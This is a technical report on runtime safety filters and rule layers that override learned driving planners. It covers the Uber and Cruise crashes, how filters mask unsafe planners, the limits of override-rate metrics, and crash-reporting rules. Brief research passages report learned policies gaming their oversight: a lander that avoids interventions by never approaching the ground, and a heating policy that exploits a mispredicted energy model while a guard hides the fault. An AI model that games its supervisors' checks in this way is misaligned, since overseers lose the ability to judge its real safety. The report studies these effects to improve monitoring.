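*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for weighing these errors. Safety gain is the improvement from the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor's interventions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports all three for a vision system that helps aircraft land. One monitor checked whether conditions were within the system's intended range, and another checked whether the image looked unlike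 the training data. Together they cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. The second monitor could reject foggy images that the vision system handled well, because it did not check whether the system's answer was right.

A rule layer that checks the trajectory itself avoids that mistake, but a phantom obstacle will still make a good trajectory look dangerous. Engineers can raise the threshold for braking or require more sensor readings to confirm the obstacle, but either change may delay braking for a real pedestrian.

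### Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's engineers made such a trade in a test car that later killed a pedestrian. This crash and the Cruise crash described below show how intervention logic can be suppressed or misfire, though neither is a documented case of a rule layer correcting a learned planner.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these times:

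| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software began to suppress braking |
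| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had designed the suppression deliberately, telling the NTSB that it was concerned false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³, the software held off braking for one second. In that time it could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The operator received no alert when the second began. After that second, the software braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it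 sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Even without the lost second, braking within those limits would still have left the car hitting the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. The software had lost much more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when it had detected her but failed to predict her path.

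The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was inactive. Uber's system switched it off in automated mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to move clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, in which the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

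The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it, and by withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

Uber then removed the suppression period, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. It also changed its radar frequencies so Volvo's system could stay on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

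### Synergistic Simplex

Another way to reduce false overrides is to give the rule layer more information about the scene and give the planner a chance to correct its plan. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds both to the group's earlier design, Perception Simplex, which pairs a learned driving system with a simple lidar detector. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. In the earlier design, if the learned system misses an obstacle that the detector considers critical, the car makes a full stop. Because the detector has no information about lanes, the car may also stop for something beside its path.

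In the new design, when the learned system's action violates a constraint, the safety layer sends back that constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and the learned system proposes a new action. The car carries out the new action if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The learned system also sends its estimate of the lane boundaries to the safety layer, which then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

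Using learned lane estimates brings back the danger of a shared error. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer use a learned output only if it neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. They show that the car then stays protected if only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, the probability of a system failure is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with the learned system alone
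- f₁ with the older design
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new design

Here f₁ is the chance that a lane fault leads to a system failure, f₂ is the same chance for an obstacle fault, and f₃ is the chance that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer. If all three are 0.5, the results are 75, 50 and 62.5 percent. The new design is therefore worse than the old one when both functions fail together. In the experiments, a single end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so double failures may not be rare.

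To inject faults, the researchers recorded the learned system's actions on an empty road in the CARLA simulator and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present, as if the system had missed it. They ran each configuration ten times:

| Configuration | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in lane: routes completed | Obstacle near lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
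| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With lane information added | 0 | 0 | 7 |

No car hit the obstacle near the lane, so the older safety layer didn't need to stop for it. After lane information was added, the layer used emergency braking much less often and usually just released the throttle. The car still took about 15 seconds to finish a route, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned system alone.

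The end-to-end network couldn't accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the request for a new action separately, with a different planner in nuPlan. The car completed 29 of the 39 runs that put an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the braking zone. They contrast this with the CARLA runs, where every car stopped, but the change of planner makes it hard to tell how much the request contributed.

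The tests also assumed working sensors, correct lane estimates and no other traffic. The safety guarantee applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. These results are good evidence that lane information prevents needless stops beside parked obstacles, but they don't cover phantom objects or crossing pedestrians.

### When the fallback is wrong

Braking in lane is a sensible response to a stationary truck, but it can be dangerous on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend. Many self-driving systems aim for a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a suitable place. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce crash risk. It doesn't guarantee the least dangerous outcome.

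A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how large the difference can be. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and she ended up underneath it. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, which traced what happened next:

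1. Most of the pedestrian's body was hidden from the lidar sensors just before the impact, so the software misjudged her position and recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one.
2. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software chose a milder response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software didn't accept the position.
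4. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove on and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

The car stopped because the body of the woman underneath it had made one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. The software never recognised that a person was there. Koopman notes that without the apparent fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

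The car's prediction software was learned, but the pull-over was a programmed response to a collision rather than a replacement for an unsafe proposal from a learned planner. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, but the programmed response was suited to a different kind of collision from the one that occurred.

Exponent and Koopman disagree somewhat about whether the first impact was also a case of late intervention. Exponent calculated that the car had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the pedestrian, but the car sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before. Since she had landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact, Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warning signs. Nearly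 five seconds before the impact, the car's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but its software checked only for conflicts with the car's own path. An earlier reaction would at least have given the car more time to slow down.

The car's error in dragging the pedestrian is less debatable. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would not have continued without investigating. Koopman argues that after a probable impact with a pedestrian whom the software can no longer track, the car should stay still until a remote operator approves any movement. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a minor collision, and Cruise had already come into conflict with the city over blocked roads and emergency vehicles.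 But blocking a lane is much less serious than moving a car when a person may be under it.

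## How do overrides hide unsafe planning?

If a rule layer catches almost every unsafe proposal, a car with a poor planner can have nearly the same crash record as a car with a good one. This effect, called masking, matters because the layer sometimes fails, and the car's safety then depends on the planner.

### The arithmetic of masking

Let u be the number of unsafe proposals per 1,000 miles and c the catch rate. A planner tends to repeat an unsafe proposal over many planning cycles, so u counts each dangerous encounter once. If every unsafe proposal that the layer misses leads to a crash, then

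crashes per 1,000 miles = u × (1 − c)

overrides per 1,000 miles = u × c

The second formula leaves out false overrides for now. Suppose planner A makes 10 unsafe proposals per 1,000 miles and planner B makes 100, and both run under a rule layer with a catch rate of 99.5 percent:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals per 1,000 miles | 10 | 100 |
| Overrides per 1,000 miles | 9.95 | 99.5 |
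| Crashes per 1,000 miles | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Average distance between crashes | 20,000 miles | 2,000 miles |

After 1,000 miles, the override counts will be about 10 and 100, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer could learn almost nothing from the crash counts by then. If crashes happen independently, there is a 58 percent chance that neither car has had one. The cars would have to drive c/(1 − c) = 199 times as far, or about 200,000 miles, to have as many crashes as they had overrides in the first 1,000 miles. A developer would become suspicious sooner, since after 20,000 miles planner B would have had about ten crashes and planner A about one, but ten crashes is a lot of harm to accept for that information.

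Planner B still crashes ten times as often as planner A with the overrides active, but crashes are so rare that the difference takes a long time to show. A better rule layer makes it take even longer. At a catch rate of 99.95 percent, detecting the difference from crash counts requires about 2,000 times the driving distance needed without the rule layer.

The calculation also assumes that the layer catches the same share of both planners' mistakes. If planner B's mistakes are mostly simple, such as cutting across a kerb, the layer might catch 99.95 percent of them. Planner B would then crash once every 20,000 miles, as often as planner A, and their crash rates would not distinguish them however far they drove.

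Planner B is still riskier. If the layer stopped working, planner B would crash every 10 miles and planner A every 100. If the catch rate fell from 99.5 to 99 percent, planner B would have one additional crash per 2,000 miles, compared with one per 20,000 for planner A.

### Collision counts with and without the layer

SafetyNet offers the most direct evidence from driving. Vitelli and colleagues trained versions of their planner on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of human driving and ran each in simulation with and without the rule layer. Without the rule layer, a planner trained on less than 50 hours was unstable. It collided far more often than planners trained on more data, left its route, and in some cases didn't move at all. Its predictions were also less accurate. The 5-hour planner's predicted position four seconds ahead differed from the human driver's by an average of 2.52 metres, compared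 with 1.18 metres for the 300-hour planner.

Vitelli and colleagues' chart shows collisions staying close to zero for every planner with the rule layer on. They present this as an advantage, because a team can safely put an immature planner on the road and learn from it sooner. That is a fair point, but they could not have used the collision count to tell which planner was immature. So few collisions remained that one planner could have been twice as dangerous as another without anyone noticing.

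*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) shows an extreme case of the same effect in a simulated drone, which flew through narrow mazes at successive stages of its network's training. Before training, every flight without the safety layer hit a wall, but no flight with the layer on hit one, then or at any later stage. However, the untrained network never reached its goal, so a record of completed flights would have immediately revealed its failure.

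Lack of progress may be a useful warning sign in cars as well. Passiveness was the only measure that SafetyNet's rule layer didn't improve, and a planner that needs constant correction will probably brake, wait and arrive late more often than a good one. But a cautious planner does the same, so slow driving is only a reason to investigate further.

Other driving studies also report results for the same planner with and without a filter. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) tested ten learned policies on simulated maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen. The policies came from an early stage of training, when they still drove fast and crashed often. They had 1.39 collisions per kilometre without a filter and none with any of six filters that check whether the cars could still stop safely.

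*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a similar test at an intersection without traffic lights. The learned controller caused collisions in 4 of 100 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter, the collision count was zero in all three settings. The filter also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

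These results probably overstate how completely a filter would hide a planner's faults on the road. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, every vehicle cooperates and broadcasts its position and route without delay or error. Real filters have to rely on imperfect perception, so they would prevent fewer crashes, and the additional crashes would make a bad planner easier to spot.

### Benchmark scores before and after correction

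Masking can affect benchmark scores as well as crash counts. In *Mosaic*'s comparison on nuPlan with reactive traffic, post-processing raised Diffusion Planner from 82.4 to 92.90 and FlowDrive from 85.4 to 92.96, shrinking the gap between them from three points to 0.06. Someone who saw only the corrected scores would think the two learned planners were equally good, and might not realise that PDM-Closed, which consists entirely of hand-written rules, scored almost as high at 92.1.

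Post-processing does more than reject unsafe trajectories, so not all of the improvement comes from a safety check. The corrected version of FlowDrive also makes small changes while the network is generating trajectories to get a wider choice of manoeuvres, then selects among them. Good planners of every kind also tend to have similar scores near the top of this benchmark. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 in reactive traffic without applying rules afterwards, higher than the figure in Look's comparison. Readers therefore can't tell from a score of about 93 whether rules contributed to it.

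The learned planners differ much more in unusual situations. On interPlan, FlowDrive scored 37.0 without post-processing and Diffusion Planner scored 24.7. Post-processing raised FlowDrive only to 44.1. A developer who chose between the two planners by their nuPlan scores after post-processing would have missed this difference, which could matter in a construction zone.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan organisers' paper on their own competition, describes a similar pattern. The winning entry was mostly rule-based, with a learned refinement. The next three entries started with a learned model and added an optimiser, collision checking or a game-theoretic search. The organisers concluded that learned methods needed post-processing to drive in closed loop, and that this limited the learned model's influence.

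### Measuring each layer's contribution

Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, calls the problem "filter masking" and proposes a way to measure it. The experiments involve heating control in simulated buildings rather than driving, but the setup is similar. A policy proposes heating settings, and a filter based on control barrier functions adjusts them to keep the room within a comfortable temperature range. A second layer, the runtime guard, then keeps the settings close to combinations that past operation has shown to be safe.

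Wang measures three things:

- **Violation before and after correction.** A model predicts how far the temperature would leave the comfortable range under the proposed settings, and again under the corrected ones.
- **The size of each layer's correction.** Wang records the changes made by the filter and by the guard separately.
- **Behaviour with the guard off.** Each policy runs again with only the filter to correct it.

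Measuring the guard's and the filter's corrections separately showed that the guard accounted for 85 percent of the total correction for a large network trained to copy past settings. A single combined figure would have hidden how small the filter's share was.

Wang's main results are averages over 60 simulated episodes for each controller. The "intervention budget" in the table is a training method that discourages reliance on the filter:

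| Controller | Violation before | Violation after | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0.516 |
| Large network | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.590 |
| Large network, intervention budget | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Small network | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.469 |
| Small network, intervention budget | 0.053 | 0.363 | 0.259 |
| Quantum-circuit model | 0.048 | 0.316 | 0.329 |
| Quantum-circuit model, intervention budget | 0.043 | 0.305 | 0.261 |

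Wang presents the rule-based controller as the clearest case of masking, because its proposals were very bad and the corrected result looked ordinary. But it was the only controller whose predicted violation fell after the two layers acted; the predicted violation rose for all six learned policies. This complicates Wang's claim considerably, because a layer that makes a policy's results worse isn't hiding its faults by correcting them.

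The guard may be partly responsible, because it acts last and keeps the settings close to past ones, which doesn't necessarily keep the room comfortable. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two policies with the largest guard corrections had the smallest increases in violation.

The test with the guard off is better evidence that a guard can mask faults in a learned policy. The large network with an intervention budget seemed unremarkable with the guard on, using an average of 586 kilowatt-hours. Without the guard, it chose absurd combinations of settings and its energy use reached 2.6 million kilowatt-hours. Part of its training had rewarded low *predicted* energy use, and it had found settings for which the prediction was wildly wrong, a fault the guard had completely hidden.

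The method would transfer to driving with little difficulty. A developer can run the same checks on the proposed and the executed trajectory in every cycle, record how far each layer moved the trajectory, and switch layers off one at a time in closed-loop simulation.

### Why the override rate is an imperfect remedy

Since overrides are so much more common than crashes, the obvious remedy is to count them. But the count includes false overrides. If f is the number of these per 1,000 miles, then

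overrides per 1,000 miles = u × c + f

Suppose f is 90 for both planners in the first example. Planner A then has about 100 overrides per 1,000 miles and planner B about 190. Planner B makes ten times as many unsafe proposals, but its override rate is less than twice as high.

Such a large share of false overrides is quite possible. When Findeisen and colleagues trained policies on their full dataset, the drones touched no walls in the narrow test mazes, even with the safety layer switched off. In a broader test, the layer still corrected about two fifths of the proposals. Every proposal that passes the layer's test is safe, but the test also rejects many safe proposals. Most rejected proposals failed by very little, with a median score of about 1.02 against a limit of 1. A log that also records the size of each correction would distinguish these from a proposal to fly straight into a wall.

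The override rate also depends on which filter is doing the overriding. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* reports results for the same twelve cruise-control policies under several filters. Without a filter, 904 of 2,400 simulated episodes ended in a collision. With any of the filters, none did, but the filters differed in how reliably they kept the required gap to the car ahead:

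| Filter | Share of actions changed | Episodes with the gap always kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.7% |
| Barrier function, one model of the car | 8.11% | 74.4% |
| Fixed safety margin, eight models | 6.51% | 88.9% |
| Safety margin updated during the drive | 6.63% | 94.3% |
| Barrier function, eight models | 8.02% | 99.0% |

The models differ in the car's assumed weight, the slope of the road and how strongly the car responds to commands. The two barrier-function filters changed almost the same share of actions, but the car came too close in a quarter of the episodes with one filter and in only 1 percent with the other. An override rate of 8 percent can therefore occur with either good or rather poor protection, even when the policies are identical.

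Xu and colleagues found a much wider spread when they counted only the steps in which a filter fell back on a prepared braking manoeuvre. Their own filter did so 3.3 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 65.7 times for one that brakes whenever a proposal fails its check. Both filters were tested with the same policies, and neither allowed a collision. If two companies published these figures for their cars, readers would probably conclude that one planner was twenty times worse than the other.

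Changing a threshold can have the same effect within a single company. If engineers lower the layer's acceleration limit, the override rate rises even though the planner hasn't changed. In SafetyNet, excessive steering jerk and predicted contact with other road users were among the main causes of overrides. A simple count gives an uncomfortable steering movement the same weight as an imminent collision.

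Unsafe proposals that no rule covers cause the opposite error, because they aren't in the override count. SafetyNet's rules, for instance, set no limit on how close the car could come to a lane boundary. Suppose that after retraining, 20 of planner B's 100 unsafe proposals are of a kind that the layer doesn't check. Per 1,000 miles, its overrides fall from about 100 to 80, which looks like progress, but its crashes rise from 0.5 to about 20.

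Researchers have made similar criticisms of disengagement rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that they aren't a safety indicator, because human supervisors sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes fail to take over when they should. It also warns that publishing the rate gives companies a reason to lower it instead of making the car safer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the rate may fall because test drivers come to trust a system that hasn't changed. Overrides have the advantage of not depending on a driver's trust, but a company can still reduce their number by loosening a threshold.

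The override rate is most useful for comparing two versions of a planner under the same rule layer, on similar roads, with the overrides sorted by cause and size. It is much less useful for comparing companies, or for tracking one company over a period when its rules also changed.

### Situations the planner never reaches

Even a perfect record of every proposal would not show how the planner would have handled the situations its overridden proposals would have led to, because each override prevents that situation from occurring.

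Suppose a planner repeatedly proposes closing the gap to the car ahead to 10 metres, and the rule layer holds it at 40. The log will contain thousands of proposals made at 40 metres and none made at 10. Without the overrides, the planner might have revised its plan at 25 metres and braked, in which case the overrides were unnecessary. Or it might have hit the car ahead because it had seen so few examples of such close following. The log can't show which would have happened, because the planner never got closer than 40 metres.

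A rule layer also interrupts the build-up of small errors by repeatedly returning the car to safer and more familiar situations. A planner may therefore have a lower error rate with a rule layer than without one.

If the layer is also active during training, the planner may never learn to plan safely without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains how this happens with a shield, a rule layer that replaces unsafe actions. In one version of the method, when the learner proposes an unsafe action, the shield carries out a safe one, and the resulting reward is credited to the unsafe proposal. The learner then has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action and "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", so the shield has to stay on permanently.

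*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents trained with and without a shield in a version of the video game Snake. After 270,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. With the shield, all the agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained unshielded beat all those that had trained with a shield, a difference that testing with the shield had hidden. Snake is far simpler than traffic, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the game.

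The drone study also found some dependence on the safety layer. Even with the full training set, policies trained with the layer reached their goal in 96 of 108 flights when it was on and in 72 when the researchers bypassed it. With the smallest training set, removing the layer also led to six collisions, all at the same bend, where the drone arrived too fast.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests removing the shield gradually. At each step, the shield acts with a probability that falls as training continues, so that the learner begins to experience the results of its own bad choices. For a car, this would be acceptable only in simulation.

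### Training against reliance on the filter

Another approach keeps the filter on but makes each correction costly to the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) penalises a policy for every action that triggers an intervention, with the aim that the finished policy can run without the filter. Wang's intervention budget is a refinement of this idea. If L is the policy's ordinary training loss, I the average size of the filter's corrections and B the budget, training solves

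minimise L, subject to I ≤ B

The training program minimises L + λ(I − B) and adjusts the weight λ as it goes. While the corrections I exceed the budget B, λ grows and training penalises reliance on the filter more heavily. When they fall below the budget, λ shrinks and the main task loss L regains influence over the policy.

The budget reduced the total correction for all three kinds of learned policy Wang tested, but it didn't always make their proposals safer. The small network's total correction fell from 0.469 to 0.259, but its violation before correction rose from 0.029 to 0.053.

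The results from driving are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues continued training their ten unsafe policies with the filter on, and reduced the reward in proportion to how much the filter changed each vehicle's speed and steering. When they then tested the policies without the filter, collisions had fallen by 95 percent, from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. More vehicles also reached their destinations, so the policies hadn't just learned to stand still. Training for the same period with no filter and a conventional reward lowered the collision rate only to 0.59, and the policies kept colliding throughout training. Xu and colleagues do not report a run with the filter but without the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed.

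In the same experiment, the override rate understated how much the policies had improved. Collisions without the filter fell by 95 percent, but the share of actions that the filter changed fell by only about 55 percent, from 13.7 to 6.1 percent. Fallbacks to the braking manoeuvre matched the improvement more closely, falling by 93 percent, from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 steps. Counting only the most serious interventions may therefore measure improvement better than counting all of them, though this is one experiment in simulation.

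Penalising interventions has its own weakness. There are usually many ways to avoid them, and some leave the task undone. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. One training method produced a lander that avoided every intervention by staying away from the ground. A driving planner could similarly avoid interventions by never pulling out of its parking space. To prevent this, Pronovost and colleagues penalise the policy for departing too far from its original behaviour, which already contains some knowledge of the task. Xu and colleagues instead kept a reward for progress.

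A planner trained in this way also learns the particular rules of its filter. It may become too cautious in situations where the filter overrides safe plans, and it learns nothing from the filter about dangers the rules don't cover. Its override rate is a poor measure of its safety, because training directly reduces that rate. To find out whether the planner's proposals are safer, developers need to run it in simulation without the filter, or evaluate its proposals with checks that weren't used in training.

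## What can regulators and the public see of overrides?

Usually only the developer can run a planner without its filter. Everyone else must judge the planner from the car's behaviour and the company's reports. If a rule layer replaces a dangerous trajectory and the car drives on without a crash or a human takeover, the US federal reporting order doesn't require the company to report it. California requires a report only if the car brakes hard, and that requirement applies mainly during testing.

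### Who sees what

| Observer | Executed trajectory | Whether an override occurred | Proposed trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Feels it | No | No |
| Public | In videos and crash reports | Rarely | No |
| Regulator | In reports, or on request | On request | On request, if the company stored it |
| Crash investigator | Yes, from the car's data | If the company stored it | If the company stored it |
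| Outside auditor | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |
| Company engineer | Yes | If the software logs it | If the software logs it |

A passenger can't tell which component chose the car's movements. A sharp stop could be the planner responding to a cyclist, or the rule layer overriding a plan that would have hit one. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a video report on a Bay Area couple who said their robotaxi sped through a construction zone, followed by police. They could describe how the car moved, but nothing in the cabin would have shown them whether an override had occurred.

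The public can also read what companies choose to publish. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* presents twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether its software is ready for the road and describes the internal committees that apply them, but it gives no override figures. A Waymo spokesperson told Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, that the company described its AI architecture to show specialists how it differs from competitors' systems. In that description, Waymo disclosed that it has a validation layer but not how often the layer intervenes.

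Crash investigators can see much more. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could tell when Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian and when it suppressed braking, because the car had stored both. Exponent had similar access as an outside auditor of the Cruise crash, but Cruise commissioned the work. Both investigations began after someone was badly hurt, and each covered a single crash, so neither could show how often the software had nearly made the same mistake before.

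Company engineers can see the most about overrides, but only what the software logs. They can't see how the planner would have handled situations that overrides kept it from reaching.

### The US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required developers of automated driving to report crashes. NHTSA's current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

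A company must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For systems at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of those systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

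An override is therefore reportable only as part of a crash. The definition of a crash is fairly broad and includes a collision between other vehicles that the car contributed to by braking or steering. If a false override makes a robotaxi brake for a phantom object and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi company may have to report it. But if a car behind bumps the robotaxi, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company doesn't have to report anything. Minor rear-end collisions are a likely result of false overrides, so this reporting threshold excludes some of the little evidence available.

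The report may not mention the override either. If it does, the mention will most likely be in the free-text narrative, one of three fields a company may claim as confidential. The other two are the automation version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. Without the version, an outsider can't tell whether two similar crashes involved the same planner.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responds to comments on the order and leaves it unchanged. The agency rejected mandatory reports of "near-misses or successful automated interventions where no physical impact occurred" because they would increase the burden on companies. It also declined to collect total mileage, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies.

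Companies would face an enormous burden if they had to report each override as they report a crash. NHTSA estimates two hours of work per crash report and 19,208 hours a year for the whole programme. A fleet that drives a million miles a week with ten overrides per 1,000 miles would have 520,000 overrides a year, and reporting them at two hours each would take more than a million hours. A monthly total would avoid this burden because a computer can produce it from the logs.

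The agency can also consider incidents without a crash, open a defect investigation and require a company to answer specific questions. It could use these powers to request override logs, but it would first need a reason to ask.

### California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies to report disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required a human to take over. An override inside the software didn't count, because autonomous mode stayed on.

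The DMV replaced these rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the change the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports mixed failures with routine and precautionary takeovers.

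Companies that test with a driver must now report system failures in which the test driver took over. A system failure here is a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably. An override wouldn't normally qualify if the rule layer works as intended and the driver does nothing.

The new hard-braking report comes closer. Under the California DMV testing rules, a company must report any event in which the car, driving itself on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, does both of the following:

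- brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second
- loses at least 3 m/s of speed through that braking

The report must give the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. "No recognized object" is one of the possible types.

The car in the earlier examples, braking at 6 m/s² for a stopped truck, loses 3 m/s in half a second and would barely qualify for reporting. If a control barrier function slowed it at 1.5 m/s² instead, the company would not have to report it, however bad the planner's proposal was. The company also would not have to report a steering correction, or any override on a street with a 25 mph limit.

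Hard-braking reports also don't distinguish overrides from good planning. The entry is the same whether the planner brakes hard for a child or the rule layer brakes because the planner failed to. The reports are still useful, because a cluster of events with no recognised object would be good evidence of false alarms somewhere in the system.

The largest services report less than test fleets do. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies with a deployment permit to report their collisions, mileage and immobilised driverless cars. At Level 3, they must also report failures that made the driver take over. Companies submit hard-braking data from the preceding year when they first apply for the permit, but don't have to report it routinely afterwards. The mileage figures make it possible to calculate rates, which the data reported under the federal order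 do not.

In an individual case, the California DMV can ask for much more, including the software version, footage marked with the objects the car was tracking, and the braking and steering commands the system issued, which reflect the executed trajectory. The department could also ask what contributed to an incident, and a full answer might include the planner's rejected proposal. Every car must have a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must preserve that data for three years. The rule doesn't mention the planner's output.

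### UN rules and China

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to record certain events, with the time and, where appropriate, the reason. These events include switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. An override that brakes harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, so the car records it, but gentler overrides usually aren't recorded. The regulation doesn't require the car to store the rejected trajectory in either case.

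A UN working party has also drafted a global regulation for automated driving in general. In 2026 NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft, including on how the US position could relate to future domestic rules. An in-service reporting rule covers only the occurrences it lists. Unless it lists interventions by the software, it won't require a report when a car replaces a bad trajectory and no other listed occurrence follows.

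China's mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it focuses on events such as activation, takeover requests and collisions rather than disagreements between parts of the software. The recorder would probably not have to log an override that changes the car's speed only slightly.

### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Waymo's recalls show how much a company can disclose about a car's behaviour without revealing which component caused it. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 cars over flooded roads after trouble in San Antonio (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). A description of a car driving into a flood doesn't show whether the car detected the water, whether it treated the water as passable, or whether its validation layer had a rule about water.

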